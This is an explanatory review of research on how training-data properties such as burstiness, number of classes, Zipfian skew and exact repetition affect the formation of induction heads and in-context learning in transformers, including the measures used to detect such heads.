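# How training data drive or prevent the formation of induction heads

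## What an induction head is and how its appearance is measured

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, that helps the model continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B next. Induction heads are learned rather than built in, and they often form within a short stretch of training. Whether and when they form depends on the statistics of the training data, such as how often items recur within a passage and how consistently the same item follows them. Researchers have studied this dependence in small networks that match images to labels, in models of artificial sequences, and in language models trained on ordinary or deliberately altered text.

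A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, its numerical parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The loss measures how far off the predictions are. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns attention weights that sum to 1 across that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each according to its weight. Heads are arranged in layers, and each later layer uses the output of the earlier ones.

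An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. Given the sequence A B C D A, for example, the model has to predict the sixth token.

1. The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one just before it and writes down what it finds there. The second position, which holds B, now also carries the information "A came before me".
2. At the fifth position the current token is A. The induction head compares this A with the notes that the previous-token head left, finds the match at the second position, and attends there. It then copies the token at that position into the prediction, so that the logit of B rises.

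The head attends to B, the token after the earlier A. But a head compares only the contents of two positions, and B on its own contains no information about the A before it. Ordinary transformers therefore need at least two attention layers to form an induction head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. An induction head is one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). The tokens are random so that familiar phrases can't help with the prediction. Given the pattern A B … A, the head raises the logit of B for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in the training data.

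Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested how well the two-step description fits, in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. In small two-layer models, his group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's benefit to the loss remained. Exact previous-token attention preserved 99 percent of the earlier head's benefit. For the induction head, a simple rule of attending to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65 percent, and letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens recovered a further 10 percent. The description is therefore nearly complete for the earlier head and a good approximation for the induction head, which also does some looser matching.

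### In-context and in-weights learning

A model can predict correctly by using associations stored in its weights, which is called in-weights learning. For example, it can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" almost regardless of the rest of the passage. It can also use information in the current input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, it can predict the surname of a character in a new novel because the surname appeared on the first page, even though its weights contain nothing about it.

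Training strengthens an induction head only as far as copying lowers the loss. Copying helps when a token A recurs within a context and is followed by the same token each time, but that following token changes from one context to the next. If B follows A everywhere in the training data, the weights can store the pair and predict B the first time A appears, so copying adds nothing. If a different token follows A each time, even within one passage, copying raises the probability of the wrong token.

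Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built a training set that contains only this favourable case. Each sequence shows two images of handwritten characters, each with a label, and then repeats one of the characters, whose label the model has to give. Each character's label changes at random from sequence to sequence, so memorizing labels doesn't help. A two-layer transformer first plateaued at about 50 percent accuracy, splitting its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped abruptly, accuracy reached 99.99 percent, and heads in the second layer took on the attention pattern of induction heads at the same time.

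Natural text mixes favourable and unfavourable cases in proportions nobody chose. Later experiments change these proportions, for instance by varying burstiness (the tendency of an item to recur within one context) or by introducing a Zipfian skew towards a few very common items.

### The observation of 2022 and its revision

Interest in when these heads form goes back to a pattern that Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th token of a passage with the loss at the 500th, because a model that uses its context should predict later tokens better. For the first few billion tokens of training, the difference stayed below 0.15 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm). Then, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed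 there for the rest of training, in small and large models alike. In the large models, the jump came one or two percent of the way through training.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there but flattened steadily everywhere else. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and never gained much in-context learning. The group also looked at single tokens in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Across the window, predictions changed in two ways that a copying rule would produce. They improved for the end of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times, and got worse for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

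Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They rated their evidence as strong only for small attention-only models, where switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. They had no such test for the large models and only 14 or 15 snapshots per training run, so changes that seemed simultaneous might have happened at different points in training. They also acknowledged that a common cause, such as the network first learning to combine heads across layers, might produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

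The paper by Olsson and colleagues offers little evidence about the role of the data. Every model trained on a given dataset was trained on the same text in the same order, and the one alternative corpus, made up of internet books, produced the same jump. These results show that ordinary text is enough to produce induction heads, but not which properties of the text are responsible. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, discussed the role of the data in another comment published with the paper. He had found that models easily learn induction on artificial data with contexts only four tokens long, and he suspected that the minimum context length depends more on the data than on the model. He wrote that the question to ask was "how useful is induction for this task, on this dataset?"

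Later evidence has weakened the broader claim about in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function vector head encodes the task that the examples in a prompt illustrate, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that output while the model processes a prompt without usable examples can make it perform the task. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of each kind by replacing their output with its average, then measured few-shot accuracy, the share of correct answers after a handful of worked examples in the prompt.

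Yin and Steinhardt first found, as earlier studies had, that removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. But induction heads overlap somewhat with function vector heads, and heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other. With the top function vector heads left in place, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the induction heads still reduced accuracy sharply. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

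The 2022 measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, gave the reverse ranking in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The older result therefore holds reasonably well for the quantity Olsson's group measured, but it does not carry over to few-shot tasks.

Induction heads may still matter for few-shot learning by helping other heads form during training. In Pythia, a series of open models with published training checkpoints, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but heads that ended up as induction heads never had notable function vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning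 induction helps models develop the function vector mechanism. They did not test this directly by suppressing induction heads during training.

### Measures of a single head

The prefix-matching score covers the first half of the definition. The experimenter draws a random sequence of N tokens, shows it to the model twice in a row, and records how much attention the head places where an induction head should place it. In the form used by Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, the score of a head h is

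$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N} \alpha_h(i,\, i-N+1)$$

where α_h(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) illustrates the layout with A B C D E A B C D E. Here N is 5, the second A stands at position 6, and the formula picks out its attention to position 2, which holds B. A perfect induction head scores 1.

*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.869 and 0.978 in eight small open models, against about 0.011 for a head that attends at random. High scores are more likely to occur by chance in short contexts, where there are few positions to attend to. Aoyama and colleagues estimated by simulation that a score must exceed 0.72 in a four-token context, 0.35 in an eight-token context and 0.16 in a sixteen-token context to count as better than random at the 1 percent level.

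Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable because the test sequences differ. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens shown four times, Aoyama and colleagues normally 50 shown twice, and *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* 1,000 shown twice. Researchers haven't agreed on a cut-off either. Some studies count every head above a fixed score, while others count the top few percent and so find some "induction heads" in any model. Experiments with images and labels need a variant of the score. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, Singh and colleagues take the attention from the last A to the correct label 0 and subtract its attention to the wrong label 1.

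Attention alone does not establish that a head copies. Logit attribution covers that second half of the definition. It takes the head's output x, passes it through the head's output matrix W_O and then through U, the matrix that converts the model's internal state into logits:

$$(x\,W_O)\,U$$

The result is how much the head directly raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The experimenter centres these values, discards the negative ones, and divides the value for the token that should be copied by the total for all tokens in the test sequence. Aoyama and colleagues point out that this measures only the head's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers.

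That gap can be large. In Olsson and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copies text literally scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying. Another head, which helps translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, probably because later layers still have to process its output.

Researchers disagree on whether both measures are necessary. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high prefix-matching score is enough, because nearly all heads have some copying ability and it therefore doesn't distinguish between them. By contrast, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both criteria to the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. About fifty heads were in the top 5 percent on each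 measure, but only seven were in both groups. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a probe based on attention alone was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction.

The choice between the two scores matters less for dating when induction heads appear. Aoyama and colleagues found that the scores were highly correlated over training and reported mainly the first. The stricter test is safer for deciding whether a particular head is an induction head.

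Aoyama and colleagues date the appearance of induction heads by fitting three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score over training: a flat start, a steep rise and a levelling off. They define the emergence point as where the first two segments meet, and they also fit a rule to predict it. Other studies use the steepest point of the curve or the first crossing of a threshold, which can give somewhat different dates for the same run. All these methods need snapshots from early in training, but the first snapshot of the open OLMo models, for example, comes after about 4 billion tokens, when the transition is probably over.

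### Measures of the whole model

A simpler test is to show the model a repeated random sequence and count how often it predicts the right token during the second showing. This accuracy responds late because the correct token can climb from rank 50,257, the bottom of the vocabulary, to rank 2 without adding a correct prediction. In the runs of Aoyama and colleagues, accuracy rose slightly later than the scores of individual heads. They also track the average rank of the correct token because it improves as the token climbs.

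The accuracy also doesn't measure how many induction heads a model has. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate built-in module for copying. At a sequence length of 128 tokens, these models copied random sequences better than standard models of the same size, but had 4 induction heads (counting heads that scored above 0.3) compared with 13 to 15 in the standard models.

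Switching heads off connects the two levels, but removing one head at a time can mislead, because the remaining heads may make up for the loss of a head that normally contributes. Singh and colleagues studied a network with eight heads in its second layer, and removing any one except the strongest changed almost nothing. The network reached about 98 percent accuracy with only the strongest of these heads, and also with only the other seven.

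Few-shot accuracy is the most familiar measure of in-context learning but the least direct measure of induction heads, partly because many few-shot tasks have answers that don't appear in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) contrasts tasks where the model extracts its answer from the input with tasks like "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the answer, Cairo, has to come from the weights. Copying cannot solve the second kind, so success on those tasks is not evidence of an induction head.

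Accuracy on tasks whose answer appears in the prompt is not conclusive evidence of an induction head either. During its plateau, the network studied by Singh and colleagues was right half the time, whereas a random guess among the five labels would be right one time in five. It had learned to choose among the labels in the prompt but not to match the query to its earlier occurrence, which an induction head must do. High few-shot accuracy may also come from function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt found in the larger models. Few-shot accuracy alone therefore shows only that the training data led to some form of in-context learning. Identifying an induction head also requires measuring where the heads attend and what they add to the logits.

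## Image-and-label experiments on clustering, number of classes and skew

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked why language models learn in context when nobody designs their training for it. Earlier researchers had deliberately produced this ability through meta-training, in which the items or their labels are new in every training sequence, so the model can find the answer only in the context. The reshuffled labels of Singh and colleagues work this way. Ordinary text doesn't, because most words keep roughly the same meaning across passages. But text also differs from the evenly mixed data of standard machine learning. A word that has just appeared is likely to appear again soon, most words are rare, and a word's meaning depends partly on its surroundings. Chan's group built these properties into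 artificial training sets and measured how each affected in-context and in-weights learning.

### A training task with two solutions

The training data came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class with a number as its label. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model must predict. In the basic design, each class keeps the same label throughout training.

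The training set mixes bursty and non-bursty sequences. In a bursty sequence, the query's class appears three times among the eight pairs in the context. A rival class also appears three times, so that the model cannot succeed just by giving the most common label in the sequence. In a non-bursty sequence, all the images come at random from the whole collection. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context in only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the model almost always has to get the label from its weights.

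A model can solve a bursty sequence either by recalling the label from earlier training or by finding the same character in the context and copying the label next to it. Both methods give the same answer, and because the labels never change, a model trained long enough on this data could do without copying. The experiment therefore measures which method a transformer learns when either would give a low loss.

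The transformer had 12 layers and about 830,000 parameters. A small image-processing network, trained from scratch together with the transformer, turned each drawing into an input vector. Training ran for 500,000 steps.

Chan and colleagues then gave the model two tests. The test of in-context learning uses characters that never appeared in training. The context shows two of these characters four times each, one labeled 0 and the other labeled 1, and the query is one of the two. The labels are assigned at random for each sequence. The score compares only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. A model that has only learned to pick some label from the context also scores 1/2, and to do better it must match the query to the examples of the same character.

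The test of in-weights learning uses characters from training with their usual labels, but the query's character does not appear in the context. Any training label can be the answer, so chance accuracy is usually about 1/1600.

### Burstiness and the number of classes

When Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, in-context learning improved and in-weights learning got worse. Part of this follows from the design, since only the non-bursty sequences require memory. The models also learned to use the context for characters they had never seen, which is less obvious because every character in training had a fixed label they could have memorized. In some runs this ability weakened later in training.

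In-context learning needed many classes as well as bursty sequences. With 90 percent of sequences bursty, the group increased the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and in-context learning improved while in-weights learning declined. To go beyond the size of Omniglot, they rotated the characters by quarter turns and mirrored them, which gave eight versions of each and 12,800 classes. In-context learning improved further, but the larger number of classes may not be the only reason. A symmetrical character looks the same after a rotation or reflection but gets a different label each time, so some images now had several labels, which also encourages in-context learning.

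The effect probably occurs because memorizing and copying compete to reduce the same loss. To memorize a class, the model needs repeated sequences with that class as the query, and storing one character's label does little to help with the next. Copying is the same operation for every character, so every bursty sequence trains it. With 100 classes, each class is the query in one sequence out of 100, and the model can soon store its label. Increasing the number of classes to 12,800 reduces this to one sequence out of 12,800, but nine sequences in ten still train copying, so the model can learn to copy long before it has memorized many labels.

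The rarity of each class only partly explains the slow memorization. When Chan and colleagues compared models after the same number of exposures to each class, the model with 1,600 classes was still much slower to memorize. This may be because copying, once it works, removes most of the error that would otherwise train the model to store labels in its weights. With more classes, the model also has more labels to tell apart, which makes each one harder to store.

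Recurrent networks of matched size, which lack attention, did not learn in context from the same data, so the effect also depends on the architecture. Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, reproduced the effects of the data in a minimal network made only of attention layers.

### Labels and drawings that vary

Words often have several meanings, but a word repeated within one text usually keeps the same meaning. Chan and colleagues imitated this by giving each class several possible labels. For each sequence, they chose one of a class's labels at random and used it every time the class appeared. The more labels each class had, the stronger in-context learning became.

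Here, copying a label from the context directly improves the model's predictions. If a class has four equally likely labels, a model that remembers all four but ignores the context will be right only a quarter of the time. In a bursty sequence, the context shows which of the four applies. This design lies between the basic experiment, where labels are fixed and memorizing them could in principle be enough, and meta-training, where memorizing labels doesn't help.

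Another experiment varied the images instead of the labels. In the simplest condition, each class was a single drawing, identical every time. In intermediate conditions, the group added fresh random noise to the pixels at each appearance, and in the hardest, each class had all 20 drawings by different people. Chan and colleagues were surprised that in-context learning tended to increase with variation. Variation should hinder copying, because it makes the query harder to match to an earlier image of the same class, but it hindered memorizing more. The effect has a limit, because accuracy on either test cannot exceed the model's ability to recognize different drawings as the same character.

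These results and those on the number of classes suggest that a property of the data favours in-context learning when it hinders memorizing more than it hinders copying. Burstiness favours in-context learning differently, by giving the model more cases where copying succeeds.

The group also ran the in-context test on trained characters, with their usual labels replaced by 0 and 1. Accuracy was only slightly higher than for new characters, so what the models had learned depended little on the particular classes in training. It may still have depended on the labels, because the group never tested a label that was new to the model. The labels 0 and 1 had belonged to other characters during training, which Chan and colleagues think makes the test harder, if anything.

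### Skewed class frequencies

In all these experiments, every class was equally common over the training set as a whole. No model then kept both abilities at a high level, whereas large language models plainly have both. Chan and colleagues suspected that unequal frequencies might explain the difference. They drew classes from a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the class with frequency rank x is

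$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{a}}$$

The Zipf exponent a sets the skew. At 0, all classes are equally likely, and as it rises, a few classes make up more of the data. The experiment used 12,800 classes and 90 percent bursty sequences, and the researchers measured in-weights learning separately for the ten most common classes and the rest.

The formula gives the share of the data that belongs to each group of classes:

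| Zipf exponent | Three commonest classes | Ten commonest classes | Other 12,790 classes | In-context learning | In-weights learning of the ten commonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 99.92% | high | absent |
| 1 | 18% | 29% | 71% | high | high |
| 3 | 97% | 99.6% | 0.4% | lost | present, but weaker than at milder skew |

With no skew, any ten classes together make up less than a thousandth of the data, and the model memorizes nothing. At exponent 1, the most common class makes up about 10 percent of the data and the tenth most common about 1 percent, so the model sees each of the top ten often enough to memorize its label. The other classes still make up about 71 percent of the data, and for most of them the context is the only practical source of the label, so copying remains useful.

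At exponent 3, a model that has memorized the labels of the three most common classes can answer about 97 percent of queries correctly, so copying can add almost nothing to its accuracy. The skew also hurts memorization of some of the ten most common classes, because those ranked fourth to tenth together make up only about 3 percent of the data.

The labels used in the in-context test may exaggerate the loss of in-context learning at high skew. In the Zipfian experiments, these labels, 0 and 1, were the two most common in training. The most common class occurs twice as often as the second at exponent 1 and eight times as often at exponent 3. A strong bias towards the most common label would pull the score towards 1/2 even if the model still took some information from the context.

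The model's accuracy on the other 12,790 classes stayed at chance at every exponent, and Chan and colleagues conclude that the rare classes are never memorized. This holds for the great majority, but an average over so many classes can hide exceptions among the most common of them. At exponent 1, the eleventh most common class appears nearly as often as the tenth. If the test drew the rare classes evenly, as the ordinary in-weights test did, memorizing the next 50 classes would raise average accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

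Chan and colleagues also scored the models more strictly, counting all possible outputs instead of only 0 and 1. Exponent 1 was still the only one with clearly above-chance performance on both tests, but its in-context score was relatively low because the model often gave a label that did not appear in the context. The model could tell which of the two labels fitted the query when it had to choose between them, but it did not reliably use the context when it could also answer with labels memorized in training.

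### Burstiness and skew in real text

Both properties are well documented in language. Altmann, Pierrehumbert and Motter (2009), in *Beyond word frequency*, measured the gaps between successive uses of a word in a Usenet discussion group about evolution and creationism. The archive contained about 200 million words, and they studied the 2,128 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. If writers used a word at random with a constant probability, the share of gaps longer than τ words would fall exponentially. The measured shares followed a more flexible curve,

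$$F(\tau) = e^{-c\,\tau^{\beta}}$$

where c depends on how common the word is and β on how much it clusters. Random placement corresponds to β = 1, and lower values mean tighter bursts separated by longer gaps.

The words "theory" and "also" each appeared about once every 820 words in this archive, but β was 0.46 for "theory" and 0.85 for "also". On the fitted curve, the chance that "theory" comes next falls by a factor of about 12 between 100 and 10,000 words after its last use. For "also", it falls by only half. Nearly every word deviated from random placement to some degree. Names and other words for particular things clustered most, and words with an abstract logical function, such as "hence", clustered least. A word's type of meaning predicted its burstiness somewhat better than its frequency did. Altmann and colleagues found the same kind of curve in a second discussion group, two novels,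 a series of presidential debates and Newton's *Principia*.

Items that are rare overall but frequent within a passage help promote in-context learning, because the weights store them poorly and the context contains them. *Modeling Statistical Properties of Written Text* (Serrano, Flammini and Menczer, 2009) lists bursts of rare words in particular documents among the basic regularities of writing.

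*Zipf's word frequency law in natural language* (Piantadosi, 2014), a review of the evidence, reports that word frequencies are skewed with an exponent of approximately 1, and that distributions of roughly this shape occur in all languages. Chan and colleagues found both kinds of learning together at the same exponent, a match they describe as a coincidence. They caution that the best exponent may differ under another training regime.

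The match to real word frequencies is also looser than it appears. Piantadosi shows that these frequencies deviate systematically from any simple formula, and that adding about 2.7 to every rank makes the law fit better. With that correction, the ten most common of 12,800 classes would make up about 17 percent of the data instead of 29. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted a little over 40 percent of them. The experiment is weaker evidence for a special role of an exponent of 1 than for the broader claim that moderate skew lets a model memorize the common items while the rare ones keep copying useful.

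Two features of the design limit what it can establish about induction heads. Chan and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not examine any attention heads. They also computed the loss only on the query's label. By contrast, a language model has a loss at every position, so each repetition in a passage can train copying. It also learns grammar, facts and much else from the same text. They listed symbolic inputs and next-token prediction among the extensions still to try.

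### Exact copies within a sequence

Repetition in the image experiments also differs from repetition in text, because a recurring Omniglot character is usually a different drawing, while a recurring token is exactly the same input. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* whether this difference explains why in-context learning is robust in language models but fragile in image models.

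They adopted the design of Chan's group, in which each sequence had eight image-label pairs and a query, and 90 percent of sequences were bursty. In their new condition, the three images from the query's class were exact copies of the query image instead of different drawings. Their in-context test included a harder version with four new characters shown twice each. On Omniglot, ordinary bursty sequences produced in-context learning, as before, but exact copies made it stronger and more stable.

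Bratulić and colleagues then reduced the number of repetitions. Three examples of the query's class worked better than one when they were ordinary drawings, but a single example was enough when it was an exact copy of the query. They conclude that burstiness is not essential. (In an appendix caption they write that one copy is not sufficient, but the "not" is probably a slip, because they conclude in the same sentence that high burstiness is unnecessary.) Their conclusion depends on the definition of burstiness, since a sequence with a single copy of the query still contains an item that recurs within the context far more often than it would by chance. The result shows that one recurrence can replace several if the match is exact, but it does not show that a model can learn to copy without any recurrence.

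Their explanation is that the previous-token head, which here links each label to the image before it, and the later matching head lower the loss only together, so training does little to push either one to form first. The network also has to learn to recognize two different drawings of the same character, which is hard. With exact copies, matching is trivial from the start, and the model can develop the previous-token head before it has learned to recognize images well.

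To check this, Bratulić and colleagues measured attention in a smaller transformer with three layers of one head each. When the model was trained with exact copies, labels attended strongly to the images just before them, and the query attended to the correct label. When it was trained on ordinary bursty sequences, images attended mainly to other images, no previous-token head formed, and the model did not learn in context. This pattern fits the explanation, but it comes from comparing a model that succeeded with one that failed, and almost any account of how copying works would predict the same difference in attention. Switching off heads or making matching easier by some other means would have tested the explanation more directly, but the group did neither.

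This result is consistent with the earlier finding about variation, because the two experiments repeated images in different ways. Chan and colleagues found in-context learning weakest when each class had only one drawing, so every recurrence was also an exact copy. Such a class looks the same throughout training, which makes it easy to match but also very easy to memorize. Bratulić and colleagues copied the image only within a sequence and kept the class's full variety across the training set, which makes matching easier without making memorizing easier. Text contains both kinds of repetition, within a context and across training examples.

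Exact copies made the largest difference on photographs and textures. Bratulić and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs), Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and DTD (textures). Ordinary bursty sequences produced no in-context learning on any of these datasets, while exact copies produced strong in-context learning on all three and left in-weights learning largely unaffected. The group attributes the failure of ordinary bursty sequences to the difficulty of matching complex images. But the datasets supplied only 80, 91 and 37 training classes, against 1,600 for Omniglot, and so few classes would probably have prevented in-context learning even with simple images. The comparison does not separate these two causes, though it does show that exact copies can overcome the obstacle, whichever it was.

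### Making memorization harder

The number of classes mattered in their Omniglot experiments too. Without exact copies, in-context learning was poor and unstable with up to 600 classes. It was much better with 1,000 but still failed occasionally, and it was reliable only with more. Chan's group had attributed the effect to having many rare classes. Bratulić and colleagues see rarity as one of several ways to make memorizing harder, and they tried others.

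Bratulić and colleagues also tested label swapping. In 20 percent of all sequences they replaced the query's label with that of another class chosen at random, and in bursty sequences they made the same change to the matching examples in the context. In-context learning then appeared even with 200 classes, where it had been absent. They read this as further evidence that difficulty drives the effect, but swapping both adds noise that slows memorizing and creates sequences that only copying can solve. Since 90 percent of sequences are bursty, about 18 percent of the training set can be solved only by copying. These sequences resemble those that Chan's group created with multiple labels, and they might be enough on their own to produce in-context learning.

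When Bratulić and colleagues used an image-processing network already trained on other images to feed the transformer, the model memorized labels quickly and did not learn in context. A pretrained network should also make it easier to recognize two drawings as the same character, so it should have helped if easy matching were enough for in-context learning. Instead it hurt, which suggests that the balance between memorization and in-context learning matters more than the difficulty of either one alone.

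Holding the number of training images constant, Bratulić and colleagues got better in-context learning from Zipfian data than from balanced data. This appears to conflict with the decline that Chan and colleagues found as skew increased. But Chan's group kept the number of classes at 12,800 and changed only the skew, while Bratulić's Zipfian sets had more than twice as many classes as the balanced sets, for example 463 against 200 for about 3,600 images. The advantage of the Zipfian sets may therefore come from the additional classes. Balanced data with exact copies worked better still.

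In a harder test, Bratulić and colleagues trained a model on electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements, then tested it on three datasets from other sources, where chance is 33 percent. With ordinary bursty sequences, accuracy stayed between 33 and 34 percent. Label swapping raised it to between 35 and 39 percent, and swapping combined with exact copies raised it to 38, 40 and 48 percent. Accuracy improved on all three datasets, but the gains were small on two. The group reports no run with exact copies alone, so their separate effect is unknown.

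Bratulić and colleagues also counted exact repetitions in 50 million tokens of text from Wikipedia and two collections of web pages, using windows of 2,048 tokens. They found many repeated phrases, some 20 tokens long, with large differences between kinds of text. One Wikipedia list of mythical figures repeats almost the same clause about a wedding and a battle in entry after entry. Such passages give a language model long exact matches, so it doesn't have to recognize a new drawing as an image model does. The group did not train language models with and without these repetitions, so the effect of the repetitions on text models remains an inference from the results on images and EEG.

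## Which data changes act on the induction head itself

A change in the training data can raise in-context accuracy by helping the induction head form, or by slowing memorization, which leaves more error for the head to remove. The image experiments measured only accuracy, so they could not separate these two effects. Later groups repeated the task, or simpler versions of it, in networks with one or two attention layers, where they could inspect the attention patterns, replace parts of the network with formulas, and speed up or slow down one part while the rest trained normally.

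### The same data effects in a two-layer network

Reddy, in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, replaced the handwritten characters with random vectors of 63 numbers. Each class k has a central vector μ_k, and each item of the class is a noisy copy of it:

$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\,\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Here η is fresh random noise, and ε sets how much the items of one class differ. The context contains eight items, each followed by its label, and the network must label a ninth item, the target. There are only 32 labels, so many classes share one. The network has two single-head attention layers, followed by a three-layer classifier without attention. Only the attention layers can bring in information from the context, while the classifier can memorize each class's label.

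Each class keeps its label throughout training, and in the standard setting every context includes an item from the target's class. The model can therefore reach zero loss either by memorizing each class's label or by copying the label from the context. Reddy changed one property at a time, starting from the values in the second column.

| Property of the data | Starting value | Change | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
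|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,024 | more | improves | declines |
| Items from the target's class in the context | 1 | more | improves | declines |
| Noise within a class (ε) | 0.1 | more | improves | declines |
| Zipf exponent | 0 | 1 | high | common classes only |
| Zipf exponent | 0 | well above 1 | lost | common classes only |
| Share of bursty sequences | 100% | any lower share | absent in the end | high |

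When all classes are equally common, in-context learning appears once there are so many classes that memorizing them takes longer than learning to copy. The number of classes at which this happens is not fixed. The same network memorized the classes perfectly when the contexts gave no help, so limited capacity does not explain the decline of in-weights learning.

The result in the last row differs from the image experiments, where in-context learning appeared when 90 percent of sequences were bursty. Reddy argues that copying cannot bring the loss to zero if some contexts lack the answer, so memorizing still lowers the loss. But the same was true in the image experiments, so the two networks probably differed in how quickly they memorized relative to the length of training. Reddy's network did learn both methods when some training sequences contained only new classes with random labels, which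 a model can solve only by copying. The label swapping used by Bratulić's group probably helped for the same reason.

### Evidence that the jump is an induction head

Reddy examined the network while training it on data that included these new-class sequences, because they made it learn to copy sooner. In-context accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped to 100 percent. During the slow phase, attention in the first layer was still uniform, and the network picked one of the eight labels in the context more or less at random, which is right one time in eight instead of one time in 32. The two steps of an induction head appeared at the jump, when each token in the first layer began to attend to the one before it and the target in the second layer began to attend to its correct label.

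Attention patterns that appear at the same time as a jump need not cause it. Reddy therefore built a simplified network in which two numbers replace both attention layers. One number, b, sets how strongly a token attends to the one before it. The other, m, sets how strongly the target attends to a label whose preceding item matches it. For a context of N items with one match, the attention that the target pays to the correct label is approximately

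$$\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+N}$$

When there are eight items and b is zero, only a ninth of m counts towards y, and when m is zero, b has no effect. Increasing either number does little to lower the loss until the other has grown, which helps explain why the rise is abrupt.

When trained together with the full classifier, this simplified network reproduced the jump and the effects of the number of classes, repetition, noise and skew. Its attention can only act as an induction head, so forming that head is enough to produce all four effects. The full network's attention patterns suggest that it works the same way, although the simplified network's results do not prove this.

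Once the head works, the loss is close to zero on every class and memorizing stops. Reddy suggests that the data effects reflect the relative speed of memorizing and copying. More classes and more noise slow memorizing, while more matching items in the context speed up copying.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels so that memorizing could not help the network, and a change in the data could affect performance only through the copying circuit. Training on fifty characters, with one drawing each, was enough for the network to copy labels correctly for characters it had never seen. The image experiments with fixed labels had needed hundreds of classes or more. The difference suggests that the additional classes served mainly to slow down memorizing.

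To find out which part of the circuit a data change affects, the group trained networks in which some parts worked perfectly from the start, a method they call clamping. At every training step, they overwrite chosen activations (the intermediate values that the network computes from its input) with the values that a perfect version of that part would produce. The other parts train normally. If the loss falls without a plateau, the parts still in training can each be learned without another forming first. Snapshots of an ordinary run cannot show this, because each part's progress in such a run depends on the others.

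Singh and colleagues clamped different combinations and arrived at three subcircuits:

- **Layer 1** attends to the previous token and copies its content forward.
- **Match** compares the query with the copied content and directs attention to the correct label.
- **Copy** carries that label to the output.

Supplying only the attention pattern of a previous-token head hardly changed the loss curve. Supplying the whole layer 1 subcircuit shortened the abrupt drop to a little over a third of its usual length. The loss fell smoothly from the beginning when only the copy subcircuit had to be learned, and almost as smoothly when only the match subcircuit did. These runs show that copying has to develop alongside the other two subcircuits before the head can work, although earlier work had usually treated it as the easy part.

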